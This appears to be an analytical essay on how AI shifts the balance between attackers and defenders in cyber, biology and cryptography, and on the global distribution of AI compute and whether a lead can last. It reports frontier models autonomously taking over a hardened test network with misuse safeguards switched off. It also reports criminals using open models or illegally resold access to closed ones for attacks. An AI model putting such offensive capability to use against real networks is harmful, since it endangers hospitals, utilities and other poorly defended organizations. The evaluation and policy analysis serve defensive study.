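By December, AI models could take over a harder cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building and securing the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

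The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) specifies that OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so a member of the public could not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error also gave the models a head start and that no security team was watching. The missing security team matters most for judging the balance between attackers and defenders, because barriers that only slow an intruder do little good if nobody is watching.

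Even so, the result does not seem like good news for defenders. Zero Energy followed many recommended security practices, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold out for much longer. A well-run network now needs people or software that can detect a capable intruder within hours, including at night.

The same kind of model can also help defenders find security flaws first. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for flaws in a copy of the institute's research platform. The staff found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI had engineers available to check each finding and make the repair, but many organizations don't.

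### Organizations that repair slowly

Most organizations a country depends on don't have a security budget like Google's. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call companies with small security staffs, old software and slow updates *trailing-edge organizations*. They argue that models of the offense-defense balance leave these organizations out because they assume defenders see the danger and spend accordingly. Even inexpensive defenses make little difference if attackers invest and defenders don't. British government figures they cite suggest that this underinvestment is common. Only 32 percent of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication.

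Until recently, this neglect was a fairly reasonable risk. An attack took skilled human labor, and there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. Suppose a criminal has a one-in-ten chance of extorting $20,000 from a small manufacturer. The attack is worth $2,000 on average, so nobody will spend $10,000 of an expert's time on it. At $168 an attempt, it becomes very profitable, even if the odds are much worse than those in AISI's test. Murphy and Stone expect AI to expose trailing-edge organizations to more attackers and to give them less time to install a fix before someone exploits the flaw.

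A hostile state doesn't need to make money from an attack, but it too has had a limited number of skilled operators. With AI, it could attack hundreds of water companies and hospitals at once. That would be serious coercion even if the defender's army and largest technology firms were untouched.

British officials now report something like the pattern that Murphy and Stone predicted. Software makers issued fixes at record rates during the summer of 2026, but *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by early November Britain's cyber defense agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had seen no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency announced a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. None of the weaknesses involved was new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in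 AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes British organizations' exposure to years of buying "tech on the cheap".

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that AI can yet handle defense for organizations that lack the staff. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, recounts his argument. Attacks suit automation because they give a clear signal of success, and a failed attack does the attacker little harm. Defensive changes often give no clear sign that they worked. They also happen on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent, so a person has to weigh each change and answer for it. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such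 as summarizing intelligence for human analysts. He is describing today's tools and institutions, and the NCSC is itself building an AI system to find and fix weaknesses across government networks. But his argument suggests that attackers will put better models to use sooner than organizations such as hospitals will use them to maintain their systems.

### Biology

Murphy and Stone point out that making a biological weapon requires a laboratory, unlike a cyberattack, which takes only a laptop. Needing a laboratory hinders attackers, but once a disease is spreading, defenders face far greater difficulties. They have to identify the pathogen, develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or drug, and deliver it to billions of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites work finding that offense has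 the advantage in this field.

Defense against a new pathogen is slow for reasons that AI only partly removes. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators in Europe and North America first approved a fully tested vaccine that December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. An unchecked outbreak that doubles every five days would grow about a millionfold in that time. AI can speed up the design of a candidate vaccine, but trials still have to wait for participants' bodies to respond, and factories and clinics have limited capacity.

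Controls on specialized biological AI tools are weaker than those on large language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, 23 percent of the best-performing biological tools have a high potential for misuse, and only 3 percent of 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards. By contrast, several large developers released models with additional protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

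Disease is still a poor weapon for a power that wants to rule others. An epidemic crosses borders and would kill the attacker's own people unless they had been immunized first, which is difficult to do secretly. The advantage of offense in biology is probably more useful to a small group with nothing to lose, or to a government that threatens to destroy everyone else along with itself. Rivalry among the powers does little to restrain the small group, since deterrence only works if there is someone to retaliate against.

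### Cryptography

Encryption has long been close to the best case for defenders. Adding one bit to a secret key requires almost no extra computation from the defender and doubles the work of an attacker who has to try every key. A mathematical discovery can destroy this advantage, and in late 2026 AI began to make discoveries about encryption systems.

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers of results from an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack, and the other three strengthen the case that some kinds of lattice systems are secure. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows much more slowly with the size of the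 problem than exponential time. For a problem of size *n* = 1,024, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would need 2¹⁰²⁴, while one that takes *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* would need 2¹⁰⁰. Even 2¹⁰⁰ steps are far beyond any computer, so such a result can be a large theoretical advance without threatening anyone's messages.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards built on lattices. But the panel expects the attack to improve, and it advised everyone to continue moving to quantum-resistant encryption. NIST, the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

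Less is known about a second set of findings, the weaknesses that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found in cryptography now in use. The companies reported them to the US government. US officials urged a faster switch to newer methods but saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

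A defender can replace a broken cipher, and defense becomes easy again if the replacement holds. But banks, armies and phone makers need years to change their encryption, and during that time a power that knows of the weakness can read its rivals' traffic. It can also decrypt messages it recorded earlier, which no later repair will protect. Keeping a weakness secret gives defenders time, but it also leaves the knowledge with one government and two companies. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure without slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

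### Whether one weak field undoes the others

An attacker chooses where to attack, so one undefended field is enough for an attacker who only wants to cause enormous harm. A power is only as safe as its weakest field against that kind of attacker, but not necessarily against attackers with other aims.

A power that wants to dominate must also prevent its rivals from retaliating. An attack that succeeds in one field may leave the means of retaliation in another intact, as when a rival loses its power grid but still has its submarines. Weakness in one field is most dangerous when other defenses depend on it. Weaknesses in software and cryptography are therefore more dangerous than their direct damage suggests, because armies, power stations and hospitals all rely on them. Biological attacks are dangerous in a different way, because the harm is hard to contain and the attacker may be impossible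 to identify.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that defense can improve in fields where it is now weak. His essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) responds to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity with engineered diseases while human defenses do not improve. He thinks better air filtering and ultraviolet light could cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and stronger immune responses by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this reduction would bring even measles to the point where it stops spreading. He also expects software to favor defenders eventually, even if attackers have the advantage until then.

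The biological part of Buterin's answer is attractive because clean air works against unidentified pathogens, without waiting for a vaccine. But the three factors multiply only if each works independently of the others, and only where people have installed the equipment. A disease that spreads for weeks before any test recognizes it would remove the threefold gain from testing and leave a sixfold reduction. Buterin shows that a defense is possible, but not that anyone will build it before it is needed. He concedes this timing problem in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), where he considers legal liability for AI and, if that proves too weak, a temporary worldwide cut in available computing power to give defenders time.

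### Building defenses on purpose

Buterin set out his wider program, *d/acc* (defensive acceleration), in *My techno-optimism* (2023) as an alternative both to speeding up all technology and to putting AI under a single authority. Developers and funders would favor technologies that make defense easier, preferably ones people can use without relying on a large central institution. His examples include secure software, protection against pandemics, resilient local infrastructure, and tools that help people judge disputed claims.

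Buterin wants this partly for safety and partly because he believes decentralized politics thrives where defense is easy. Switzerland, with its strong cantons and frequent referendums, survived among larger states partly because of its mountains. The anthropologist James C. Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* describes how people in the highlands of Southeast Asia escaped the rule of lowland kingdoms for centuries. The open Eurasian steppe had little to stop a conqueror. If Buterin is right, easier defense would not only help several AI powers survive but also help smaller communities hold out against them.

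The examples support a link between defensible terrain and local independence, but mountains have sheltered warlords as reliably as self-governing cantons. Whether a defense protects people from oppression depends on the size of the group that can mount it. Encryption on a private phone protects one person, including from the government. A missile shield or a national network of AI defenders protects whoever runs the state, and may help them watch everyone else. D/acc is a better safeguard against oppression when it produces defenses that individuals can use themselves, and Buterin favors tools that work without a central operator to try to ensure this.

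A harder problem for d/acc is that AI for finding flaws can serve defense or attack, depending on who runs it. Publishing such a model fits the idea of defense without a central authority and would make the tool available to small organizations. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in one set of AISI tests, a full cyber-range run cost about $85 with a closed American model and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the NCSC found attackers using cheap open models too. Criminals can use the results of a $1.19 scan right away, while a hospital gains little from one if it has no one to act on the results.

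### Early access, and who gets it

Project Glasswing gives defenders the model first, so they have time to fix as many flaws as possible before everyone else gets a comparable model. This head start can be short, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. By autumn, anyone with suitable hardware could find the flaws that Glasswing firms found in April. Any flaw that the firms had not fixed by then, or whose fix users had not installed, would be open to attack.

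A more basic objection to early access, in a world of several powers, is that it protects only some of them. Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control, except that a private company imposed it. Huawei's engineers had to defend their products with weaker models while American firms removed flaws from theirs at twice the earlier rate. OpenAI was not among the launch partners either, though Google was. The supplier can also withdraw access it has granted. A power that is shut out has reason to fear that the others are preparing to attack while protected by stronger defenses. It will also suspect that a model able to find thousands of flaws in American software has been used on Chinese software too, whatever the program's rules.

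The reply is that repairs spread further than access does. A fix for Windows, Chrome or the Linux kernel is available to users in Shanghai as well as in Seattle, and leaving a widely used program broken to treat everyone equally would mainly help criminals. Outside researchers' work also spread to other code. Those who had concentrated on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code outside China. They also reported more in Chinese products, though Mosk's estimate there is based on few people. Part of the shift may continue an earlier trend, but its direction is consistent with researchers leaving code that a better-equipped team is already searching.

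This reply works fairly well for shared software but poorly for everything a country makes for itself. No outsider will repair the control system of a Chinese power station or an Indian payment network. A program meant to steady relations between rivals could do more without giving them the model. Its members could search widely used foreign products for flaws and report them privately to the makers, while keeping a public log of how many they had reported and when. The makers would have to trust that nothing had been held back. Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, so the American side would be giving Beijing a brief chance to exploit those flaws against any customer who was slow to update.

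### Where defense leads, and for whom

Large software vendors have the best prospects for defense. They own their code, can test every change before release, and can pay for the strongest models. They can plausibly stay ahead of attackers as long as they get each new generation of models no later than the attackers do. This has to hold for every generation, because each one may find flaws that the last one missed. For a power that is months behind, losing access to frontier models therefore puts its defenses at risk, even if it never planned to attack anyone.

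Attackers currently have the advantage over organizations with outdated defenses, which exist in every country, including the leading ones. This shared vulnerability may encourage mutual restraint among the powers, but some countries are more exposed than others. A rich state can pay for security staff and replace old systems. A small country that bought cheap equipment and has no frontier AI developer can do little except install fixes quickly, and it is the most likely target for a power that wants to extract concessions without a war.

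In biology, attackers have the advantage and will probably keep it until clean indoor air and early detection are common. These defenses are unusually suitable for a multipolar world because they protect people whether or not their government is on good terms with a leading AI power. A country can also install them without alarming its neighbors. Cryptography should favor defenders again after the move to newer standards, if those standards survive further attacks by AI. Until the move is complete, the advantage belongs to whoever knows of an unpublished weakness. In December 2026, two American companies and the government they had told were known to have this advantage.

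## How unequal access to compute is, and whether a lead lasts

A country that cannot get the best foreign AI models can try to train its own, but that takes chips, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18 percent everywhere else. How dangerous this is depends on how much compute a power needs to resist the leader, and on whether the leader's advantage shrinks or grows.

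### Location, ownership and use

Shares by country show where the chips are, and therefore which government can send police to a data center or cut off its power. As for ownership, Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The 71 percent figure is close to the American share by location only by coincidence, because American cloud companies also build data centers abroad.

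The developers of the leading models mostly don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories share their parent companies' chips with other work, such as choosing which advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of use in December 2025:

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents used | 90 percent range |
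|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 |

All five together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Rented compute can also move quickly from one company to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI), as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. A company can grow faster by renting than by building, but the owner may later want the chips back.

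Comparing countries' shares of compute also exaggerates the gap between their largest projects. In *Why America Wins*, an older forecast by the AI Futures Project, China puts almost all its compute into one project with 10 percent of the world's total, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. The United States has about seven times China's compute, but on these assumptions its leading project would have at most twice as much as China's. So far, however, China's compute is spread among many competing developers.

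### China's supply of chips

China cannot easily make up the difference at home. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much weaker. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

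Huawei's immediate problem is memory. AI chips spend much of their time moving data, so the best ones have stacks of very fast memory next to the processor. Chinese factories make little of this memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced that year, it would reach only about 11 percent. By then its weaker processors would be a growing part of the problem, because American controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China and its factories cannot fit as many transistors into the same area.

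Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI scaled this up by assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, though it allowed for anything from a tenth to four-fifths. Its second estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and the amounts they handle, overlapped substantially with the first. Neither estimate includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally legal.

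Even 1.6 million H100-equivalents would be only about a third of what Google owned at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, smuggling is unlikely to close much of the gap with the American cloud companies. US policy explains only part of the shortage. In May 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese firms, but Forkast reported that the deals stalled awaiting Beijing's approval.

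### How much compute is enough

Rivals do not need equal compute to check one another. Each needs enough to defend itself and to keep its lag short.

A rough calculation can convert a shortage of compute into a lag in time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose the follower's stock of compute also triples every year, as the world's did in 2025. Together, these would multiply the follower's effective compute by about 8.5 a year. A follower with half the leader's compute would then reach the leader's current level in about four months, one with a seventh in about eleven months, and one with a twenty-fifth in about a year and a half.

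China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, yet its best open-weight models are only three to seven months behind the best publicly available closed ones. One reason is that a developer can catch up partly by copying. Another is that the American total includes much compute that no frontier developer uses.

As in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, whether a lag of some months is short enough depends on how long a decisive attack would take to prepare. An eleven-month lag would be harmless if preparation took three years, but fatal if it took six months.

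How much compute a country needs for defense depends on how much the leader can spare for attack. If the United States devoted a tenth of its compute to breaking into Chinese networks, China would need about 70 percent of its own to match the effort. It might manage with less, since several independent layers of security can hold off attackers who far outnumber the defenders. But China can't use the same compute to train its next model, so a power that can barely protect itself today may fall further behind. A small country has almost no frontier compute to divide between defense and training.

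### What narrows a gap and what widens it

More efficient algorithms help a follower meet a fixed need, such as running a model good enough to find the flaws in the follower's own power grid. Woodward and Rogoyski note that developers in 2026 could spend a few million dollars to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions in 2023. But efficiency alone does not reduce the leader's advantage. If both sides need half as much compute for the same result, a leader with seven times the chips can still do seven times as much.

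Copying reduces the leader's advantage because the follower skips work that the leader had to do. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce simply by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved with computing time. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers. This method, called distillation, is hard to prevent while the stronger model is for sale.

Open-weight models save a follower the cost of training a model, but not the cost of running it. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run it. British and American government testers found that it took over a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. On a harder test, writing exploits for 41 flaws in browser software, it never gained full control,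 while the best closed models gained it about twenty times. A country that relies on open models may therefore do well at common tasks but be unable to defend itself against the most skilled attacks.

The gap could widen quickly once AI does most AI research, because compute would then run the researchers as well as their experiments. A company with seven times as many chips as a rival could run seven times as many of both. It could also keep its best systems to itself, which would make them harder for rivals to copy.

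Money could have a similar effect even without such a speed-up. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they have less to spend on chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If two developers together had 20 percent of the world's compute and kept growing that much faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because spending on AI hardware is already approaching $1 trillion a year and cannot keep multiplying unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

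### When an economic lead feeds on itself

These influences work against each other, and determining which is stronger requires a model. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc, where the leader has a temporary head start. The leader gains a *decisive economic advantage* if the gaps between the two then widen by themselves, so that nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time. This advantage gives the leader the resources to dominate others, though it may not want to.

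The model tracks a technology gap *T* (how good each side's AI is), a deployment gap *D* (how widely each economy uses it) and a hardware gap *H* (how much computing capacity each has). Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use gives developers experience that improves the AI. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware. But followers copy technology, markets become saturated, and rivals build their own chip factories, which all tend to narrow the gaps.

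One of Sytsma's illustrative futures, the "stable gap", uses moderate values for all these effects. After the head start ends, the gaps change each year as follows:

- Change in *T* = −0.15*T* + 0.2 × (the smaller of *D* and *H*)
- Change in *D* = 0.4*T* − 0.15*D* − 0.4 × (*D* − *H*), where the last term applies only if *D* is larger than *H*
- Change in *H* = 0.05*Y* − 0.15*H*, where *Y* is the income gap

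The first equation uses the smaller of *D* and *H* because developers learn only from AI that actually runs. If the leader wants to deploy more than its chips allow, hardware sets the limit.

The test for whether a lead lasts depends on which of four cases applies. Hardware may or may not limit deployment, and investment may respond quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. In the stable-gap example, hardware is the limit and investment responds quickly. The income gap is then *T* + *H*, which leaves two equations that determine the outcome:

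- Change in *T* = −0.15*T* + 0.2*H*
- Change in *H* = 0.05*T* − 0.10*H*

The hardware gap now fades by 0.10 instead of 0.15 because the leader reinvests some of the income from its extra hardware. Both gaps shrink if the product of their fading rates exceeds the product of the boosts they give each other. The first product is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 and the second is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010, so the lead eventually disappears. The deployment gap fades too, since it follows the other two.

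If chips were plentiful, the lead in this example would keep growing. Technology and deployment would reinforce each other without limit, and the comparison would be between 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The chip shortage in the original example prevents this runaway growth.

Stability should not reassure the follower much, because solving the two equations shows that the slower part of the gap takes about 32 years to halve. A small rise in reinvestment would also end that stability. On Sytsma's scale, the reinvestment figure of 0.05 corresponds to spending roughly 5 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. At about 6.4 percent, the gap would stop shrinking, and above that it would grow.

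### What the simulations can and cannot tell

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment responds | Gap closes in the long run | Gap grows, but income gap under hundredfold after 20 years | Income gap reaches hundredfold |
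|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Across all combinations, about 20 to 24 percent of runs converged and 39 to 62 percent reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged, because convergence depends on the feedbacks. The head start mainly determines how far apart the two sides are when the feedbacks become dominant.

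These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The most important value is the effect of the technology gap on itself, which is negative if followers catch up by copying and positive if better AI helps the leader pull further ahead. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws were positive. Given the other ranges, a positive value always makes the gap grow, so the choice of ranges guaranteed that most of the simulations would diverge. If the range had ended at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

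The upper limit of 0.50 is partly guesswork. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that rivals copy three quarters of the gain. If they copied nine tenths, the limit would be about 0.2.

The simulations are more informative about what causes extreme gaps. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology. In the other 82, followers copied successfully, but the gap still reached a hundredfold, nearly always because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware. In runs where the income gap grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, which would hardly stop the follower from resisting.

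Sytsma also tested whether a follower could recover after the leader had become five times richer. In the more effective strategy, the follower restricted the leader's access to computing hardware and slowed its research. At medium strength, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5 percent of the roughly 80 runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6.2 percent of the runs with it. In practice, a follower would need to control something the leader cannot replace, as the Netherlands does with advanced lithography machines and Taiwan does with chip manufacturing. Most countries have no comparable leverage over the United States or China.

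The model leaves out alliances and wars. It assumes that AI can replace all human labor and that followers copy at a constant rate, however far behind they are. Sytsma notes that a runaway lead could level off at a large but finite size if copying became easier as the gap grew.

### Outgrowing everyone without attacking

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a leading country might not need to disarm anyone if its economy became much larger than all the others combined. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with twice its neighbor's output stays twice as large if both grow at the same rate. But once AI and robots can do all human work, a country can turn output into more labor, which produces more output. Davidson thinks growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger, so the larger country would also grow faster.

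He illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), in which *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* sets the pace. Output rises without limit as *t* approaches 1/(*kY*₀), which is sooner for a larger country. If one country starts twice as large as another, it is three times as large halfway to its own limiting time, six times as large at 80 percent of the way and 51 times at 98 percent. No real economy can grow without limit, so the formula can describe only a period of acceleration.

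Trade weakens the argument considerably. Countries that trade grow together, so their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson finds it plausible that AI would take the United States past half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

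Dependence on foreign suppliers is a weaker objection. No country can make advanced chips alone, and a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But a country whose economy doubles every year could recover in less than two years. It could also avoid the drop by withdrawing from trade gradually.

The strongest objection to the idea of a lasting lead is that technology spreads, as Davidson acknowledges. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. A German manufacturer could use American AI to design robots and build them in Germany, where those robots could build more. To stop this, Washington would have to forbid very profitable sales, guard against espionage, and keep foreigners from taking exported machines apart. Davidson expects a country to succeed only with a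 large, well-coordinated effort, perhaps after a small group had seized power or as a way to shut out authoritarian states.

A coalition that tried this might also worry about its own members. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this worry would deter a group with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can stop parts of it from breaking away.

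Davidson adds that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A single company could in theory outgrow the rest of the world too, but he considers this unlikely. Starting with $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery, it would have to double its stock every month for nine months to overtake the $400 trillion of physical capital that everyone else has. It would also need to keep its monopoly on frontier AI and stay free of government control throughout.

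Davidson and Sytsma use different mathematics, but in both accounts the outcome depends mostly on how fast followers can copy the leader. Even a large compute gap need not become permanent if they can copy quickly. If the leader can keep its best systems to itself, its rivals face a danger that is hard to resist in the usual ways, because nobody has broken a treaty or crossed a border. Rivals therefore have no obvious moment to respond, and responding gets harder each year.

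### The case for keeping compute unequal

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips to preserve its lead. Supporters of these export controls consider some powers more dangerous than others, and would rather rely on one country's restraint than on a balance between two. A longer lead could also give the leader time to make its systems safe before a rival catches up, if it uses the time that way.

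Export controls seem to be working on hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei would produce only about 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, even if it made four million chips that year. It warns that selling China the H200 could significantly erode the American advantage. The controls have had much less effect on models, since the best Chinese models are only months behind despite the large gap in chips. The controls would matter more if AI research came to depend mainly on running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers.

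Technology controls can fail to stop a technology from spreading, and they can push rivals to build their own. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the knowledge spread anyway and the government had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000. It also kept the ability to deny others its GPS signals, and Europe, Russia and China responded by investing in their own navigation systems. Chips are harder to copy than encryption software, so controls on them should work for longer, but they also give China a strong reason to develop its own supply, even at very high cost.

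Another argument for unequal access applies to friendly countries too, because each new holder of frontier AI might misuse it or lose control of it. Suppose each holder has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is then about 33 percent with two holders and about 87 percent with ten.

The calculation treats all holders alike and assumes that none of them can prevent a catastrophe caused by another, though a multipolar world is supposed to make such prevention possible. Giving a third bloc enough compute to defend itself adds one holder, a government with cities and an economy to lose, while publishing a model's weights adds everyone who can afford the hardware. The objection is therefore much stronger against unrestricted publication than against a somewhat more equal distribution of chips among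 a few powers.

### Access that another government can revoke

For most countries it is cheaper to use a foreign model than to build one, but they can lose access quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users fast enough, so it shut the models off for everyone. International access to Fable, the more widely used model, returned on July 1 with tighter safeguards.

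Allies received no warning of the order and were not exempt at first. The French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model, rather than to chips or weights. China's draft export controls could let it restrict access to future Chinese models in the same way.

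Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees, including published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. Such guarantees would help against a hasty or careless decision like the one in June. They would help much less in a serious dispute with the supplier, when they matter most, so a country cannot rely on American AI to resist American pressure. Access may also come with political conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

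A fallback is more dependable than a supplier's promise of continued access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep the weights of an open model on domestic computers. They estimate that enough domestic capacity for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. This fallback keeps hospitals and ministries running, but it does not make a country an AI power, and it leaves defenders with a weaker model than the best attackers have.

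### Building and pooling compute

Europe has the money to attempt more than a fallback. It has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. On current plans, that share would rise to 8 percent in 2028 and fall back to just over 5 percent by 2031, because others build faster.

The European Union's main project is a set of "gigafactories", large computing centers with around 100,000 AI chips each. Early plans called for four or five. In November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. Seven centers of that size would have about 700,000 chips in total, while Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000 and its owner plans to reach a million.

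Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious path to 15 percent of world compute by 2031, or about 56 gigawatts of data centers. At the end of November, the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed reaching the same share by 2030, as EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). By the rough calculation above, a bloc with 15 percent would be less than a year behind a leader with 60 percent, if it could concentrate its compute as well as the leader. That might be close enough for Europe to count as a third power.

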